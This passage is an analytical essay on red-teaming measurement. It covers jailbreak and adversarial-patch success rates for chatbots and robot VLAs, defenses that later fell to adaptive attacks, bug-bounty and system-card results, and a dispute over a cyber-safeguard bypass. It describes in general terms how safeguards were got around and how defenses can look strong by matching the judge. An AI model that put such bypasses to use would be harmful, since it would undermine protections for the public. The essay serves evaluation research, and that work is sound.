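That last result came from a patch that Lu and colleagues had computed on a model trained on simulated tasks similar to those in the test. When they instead computed the patch on a model trained on footage of real robots, the newer OpenVLA still succeeded 40 percent of the time. They call this second condition "physical", but the label seems to refer to the training data, as the tests used the LIBERO simulator. Their results thus show that a patch can transfer between related VLAs, as images sometimes did between near-identical chatbots, but are weaker evidence about printed patches on real robots.

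### Thinner or more inflated?

There is less evidence on attacks against robots than on attacks against chatbots. One project reran 30 chatbot attacks under their original settings. The physical robot tests described here used a robot dog, a ground vehicle and four types of arm, each with its own tasks, and none repeated another team's physical test on the same robot. The planners were mostly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so these trials provide little evidence about robots that use current models.

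Whether published success rates for attacks on robots are also more inflated depends on the type of attack. For language-model planners, the claim that attackers can get past the model's refusals holds up, since even simple methods worked. But the rates overstate physical harm when papers count plans or accepted commands as successes. In the trials with Blindfold, a third of the accepted commands never led to the intended act.

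For VLAs, counting ordinary failures as attack successes can make an attack with almost no effect look 25 or 40 percent successful. This inflation is comparable to the average gap of 41 points between chatbot attack success rates scored with a refusal word list and those scored with a stricter rubric. But it hardly affects the highest rates, such as those for backdoors or for patches on OpenVLA, because a robot that usually succeeds has few ordinary failures. Readers can also correct for it more easily than for a lenient judge, since they need only the robot's success rate without the attack.

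The bigger risk with the highest VLA rates is that they may be accurate for OpenVLA in one simulator but wrong for nearly everything else. Choosing the most successful configuration could make this worse, as it does for chatbots. A 100 percent rate on OpenVLA is a good reason to worry about OpenVLA, but the reruns on π0-fast show that it can't be used as an estimate for robots in general.

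## What attackers and defenders gain from the numbers they report

Attack researchers want high success rates and defenders want low ones, and there is good evidence that both make choices that favor the results they want. There is much less evidence about why they make these choices, because many of them also save time and money.

### Rewards for a new attack

In the essay *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), the researcher Javier Rando compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, a contest in which teams competed for higher image-recognition scores. Rando complains that a typical paper takes a model that people already know how to jailbreak and shows that a variant of the old method does 5 percent better. Researchers who test robustness still use the original GCG attack rather than its slightly improved successors, so these small gains seem to matter little outside the papers that report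 them.

Gains of that size are also hard to establish. In a test of 50 requests, five percentage points is two or three requests, and by the earlier calculation a lead must be at least six requests to be statistically significant.

Researchers can easily make an older attack look weak. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable combinations of settings. Its success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent, and fell to 47 percent when they removed the model's standing instructions. A new attack that succeeds 80 percent of the time would beat some of these versions of GCG and lose to others. A team could pick a weak version without noticing, because its settings would look reasonable.

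Beyer and colleagues also say that most papers report their attack at a single setting, typically the one with the highest success rate the team's resources allowed. Papers usually run GCG with its default settings, which use many steps and make it look slow, although it can do well with far fewer.

The comparison favors the new attack whether or not researchers want a weak baseline, and none of this shows that they do. A team will naturally spend more time improving its own attack, and default settings are the obvious choice for someone else's.

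Researchers get less credit for work that would correct these comparisons. Beyer and colleagues say that academics do not value maintaining shared testing software enough to justify the effort. If conferences applied Rando's advice by accepting only attacks that reveal a new kind of vulnerability, they would publish fewer small improvements, but a team that reran an old attack or found that its own idea failed would still struggle to publish.

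### What gets cited

Citations are a reward that outsiders can measure. Chu and colleagues used citations per day to estimate how widely researchers had adopted 31 safety benchmarks released between November 2022 and November 2024. Benchmarks with more prominent authors tended to be adopted more widely, with a rank correlation of 0.71. The study measured prominence by the h-index of the best-known author, which reflects how many well-cited papers that person has written.

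Benchmarks whose code ran also had significantly more citations than those with no public code (p = 0.004). But automated scores for code quality showed no significant relationship with citations, and prominent authors did not write significantly better code. Only 39 percent of the benchmarks ran as published, and another 29 percent ran after the testers fixed them. If each user fixes a benchmark differently, two papers can name the same benchmark but run different tests.

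These are correlations, and prominent researchers may make better benchmarks. Chu and colleagues did not check whether published results were accurate, so their study doesn't show that researchers benefit from exaggerating, though it suggests they might benefit from releasing working code. But only 44 percent of 382 other papers on the same topics had public code, and an accurate attack rate can look exaggerated when someone tries to reproduce it without the original code.

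### Defenses that later failed

The easiest way to make a defense look strong is to test it against attacks that weren't designed to beat it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in earlier machine-learning research, mostly on image recognition. Researchers broke more than 50 defenses published at leading conferences, often with standard methods that already existed when the defense came out. Schwinn and colleagues blame a narrow focus on improving benchmark numbers at the expense of rigorous testing.

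The same pattern has appeared in research on language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 recent defenses and got attack success rates above 90 percent against most of them, though the original papers had reported rates near zero for most.

The first figures may have been correct for the attacks the defenders tried. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. It also resisted other attacks designed, like GCG, to make a model begin its answer with a set phrase, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, which works differently. A paper that tested R2D2 only against attacks like GCG would have reported an accurate number but drawn a misleading conclusion about the model's robustness.

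A defense can also score well because it resembles the judge. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which the defense uses the judge to block harmful responses. The measured attack success rate is then always zero, even if the judge misses many harmful answers. A model that refuses everything also scores zero, and Beyer and colleagues found that few defense papers properly report how often the defense blocks harmless requests.

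Schwinn and colleagues say that safety startups may have a commercial interest in their own defenses, and that companies must balance robustness against usefulness. They think academics are freer to test systems rigorously. Academics do face less commercial pressure, but they need publications, and the 50 broken defenses had appeared at leading research conferences.

### What system cards disclose

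When developers release a new model, they often publish a system card describing how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, covers failed attacks as well as successful ones. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has extra classifiers that block risky requests about subjects such as cyberattacks. Mythos 5, available only to selected partners, lacks the relevant safeguards.

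The main tests of the cyber safeguards included two bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws:

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5 percent of tasks completed |
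| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | 0 percent of single-turn requests |

The unnamed partner and the UK institute, a government testing body, both attacked the final safeguards. The partner tried thirty known jailbreaks and none worked, but the institute's experts built a new one within hours that got answers to single questions about hacking. The two testers may have used different requests, and the institute calls its results interim. Still, a developer that had tried only public jailbreaks could have reported an attack success rate of zero.

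The public bounty's two successes in 100,000 attempts come to 0.002 percent, but this isn't comparable with the rates in attack papers, which count requests rather than attempts. Anthropic estimates that participants spent about 1,000 hours in total, or 36 seconds per attempt, so many attempts were probably small changes to earlier ones. One success per 500 hours of work might be a more useful summary. Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of tasks, so readers can't work out what share participants broke.

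Anthropic cautions that participants could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after the safeguards blocked it, and that the public bounty used a substitute model. The first two limits would tend to lower the number of successes. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind, and it completed 5 percent of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57 percent on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

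Anthropic says throughout the card whether the safeguards were on. Without them, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 trials (88 percent) on known flaws in the Firefox browser. That rate measures what the model can do, and would be a badly wrong estimate of what the public can get from Fable 5. Anthropic released the next version in September 2026 in the same two forms, so readers still need to check which form a figure describes.

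OpenAI has published a more favorable kind of figure for GPT-6 Astra, the refusal rate. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 percent, which is a large improvement, but OpenAI chose the tests. OpenAI also checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work. This confirms that it has fixed known weaknesses but gives little evidence about new ones. To look for those, it ran new rounds of automated attacks.

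### Deciding what counts as a jailbreak

A developer can have much more at stake than a test score. Within days of Fable 5's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply, and that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Amazon researchers had reportedly found the bypass that prompted the order, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

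The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic officials called it relatively simple, said that other models could do the same, and denied that it showed a flaw in the safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, said the researchers had found software vulnerabilities by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic also denied that a separate bypass, which a hacker claimed shortly after the launch, was a real jailbreak.

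The Decoder reported that Anthropic lost its flagship product for about two weeks, which clearly gave it a reason to play down the bypass, though that doesn't make its description wrong. Amazon, on the other side, would not obviously gain by exaggerating, because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. If the first factor scores zero, the jailbreak rates zero. A bypass that gives attackers only what other models already provide would therefore not count as serious, and Anthropic had described Amazon's finding as that kind of bypass.

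There is a good argument for this rule. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before anyone else would have been dangerous, but today scanners detect it. But the rule also means that a developer's count of serious jailbreaks can fall because rival models have improved, with no change to its own safeguards. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism. Under the draft, assessors may raise a calculated rating but not lower it, which limits one obvious way to abuse the scale.

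### What evaluators keep private

Independent evaluators withhold evidence too. Maple and colleagues kept the MLCommons attacks, the code and much of the judge's configuration secret. They also withheld each model's results by category of harm, because the judge made too many errors for them to give reliable margins of error.

Full openness also has risks. Chu and colleagues found 1,803 responses from jailbroken models in JailbreakBench's public files, with no warning or restriction on access. But secrecy means outsiders must take more on trust, including MLCommons' report that it could not reproduce some published rates, though one of MLCommons' member organizations has reviewed the attack code.

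Evaluators can have ties to the companies they assess. Employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA helped write the MLCommons report, and the benchmark evaluates Google's Gemma model. These affiliations are public, and the report contains no evidence that they changed the results.

Contract terms can also keep results from being published. MLCommons let a provider block publication only if the model's license or terms of use prohibited benchmarking. None of the eight models' terms did, but all eight were open models. A company that runs its own model can suspend testers' accounts, which may be a reasonable way to stop misuse but also prevents some tests the company doesn't want.

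Firms that sell testing can advertise their skill with a successful attack, but a client may prefer to hear that the safeguards held. Anthropic's card includes both outcomes. Trajectory Labs broke several tasks, 10a Labs failed on a ransomware task after about 20 hours, and a firm called ALICE could not complete any of its tasks. However, readers see Anthropic's summaries and not the firms' full reports.

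How testers are paid may also affect how many jailbreaks they find. After 2,000 submissions without a success, Anthropic switched the private bounty to hourly pay, partly to keep participants engaged. People paid only for successful jailbreaks have little reason to persist with a very hard target, so a lack of successes may partly mean that they gave up.

### Competition and practical limits

Competitors may expose false claims, as they have with defenses, though sometimes only after years. Schwinn and colleagues doubted that this would continue with language models, because testing them is expensive and many researchers lack the resources or incentive to check other people's work. Nasr and colleagues did run such a check later that year, but their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who can afford it more easily than most.

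Competition probably exposes exaggerated attacks less well than exaggerated defenses. A researcher who breaks a famous defense has a successful attack to publish, but showing that an attack works 50 percent of the time instead of 90 is a weaker result unless the attack is as famous as GCG. Teams do rerun rival attacks to compare with their own, but they benefit if the rival attack does badly.

Beyer and colleagues also answer their own criticisms. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per request, so a small test set may be all that a university team has the resources to run. Fifty requests are enough to show a large effect, and automated judges, though imperfect, are the only practical way to score large numbers of responses. They also note that machine learning has made rapid progress with flawed measures before.

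This explains the small test sets and automated judges quite well, but not the missing information. Stating how a team chose its 50 requests or how many responses it drew for each takes almost no effort. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand and call this a manageable amount of work. They also point out that small, inconsistent subsets save one team money but leave later teams to pay for rerunning every older attack to make a fair comparison.

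### Remedies and whom they bind

Logging every attempt is the easiest remedy, because software can do it automatically. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests using HackAgent, a toolkit that records each attempt. The lab that ran the study also develops HackAgent, so it may benefit when the toolkit finds jailbreaks. It had every apparent success independently judged again, which can lower the success rate but not raise it. However, teams can still choose not to keep a log, or publish only part of it. When a bounty platform keeps the log, participants can't leave out their failures, but the developer can still decide what to announce.

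Registering tests in advance, as Kaur proposed for companies, suits planned safety tests better than attack research, where a team may not know what its attack will be until it has finished searching for one. Such a team could still register the final test, including the requests, target model, judge and number of tries. But if registration is voluntary, researchers who want to choose which results to report after seeing them can opt out. Conferences could address this by requiring registration for papers that claim a higher success rate than earlier attacks.

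Shared testing software, often called a harness, would run every attack under the same conditions, which would make weak baselines harder to hide. Schwinn and colleagues want reviewers to discourage the use of attacks without open code and to expect new defenses to be tested against a broad, well-documented set of attacks. That would constrain academics, who need reviewers' approval, but not companies announcing products. The software would also have to be better than existing toolboxes, which Beyer and colleagues say researchers avoid because they are inflexible, unreliable and too complex. Defenders can train against shared attacks that never change, so a harness would need new or private attacks as well.

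Auditors with controlled access can check things the public cannot, such as whether a published rate matches the full log. Maple and colleagues say verification should rest on retained evidence and independent review, not on a developer's word alone. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that companies give researchers access to fixed versions of their models for a guaranteed period, so that a second team can attack the same system as the first. Both arrangements could constrain developers more than the other remedies, but only if someone other than the developer chooses the auditors and decides what they may publish.
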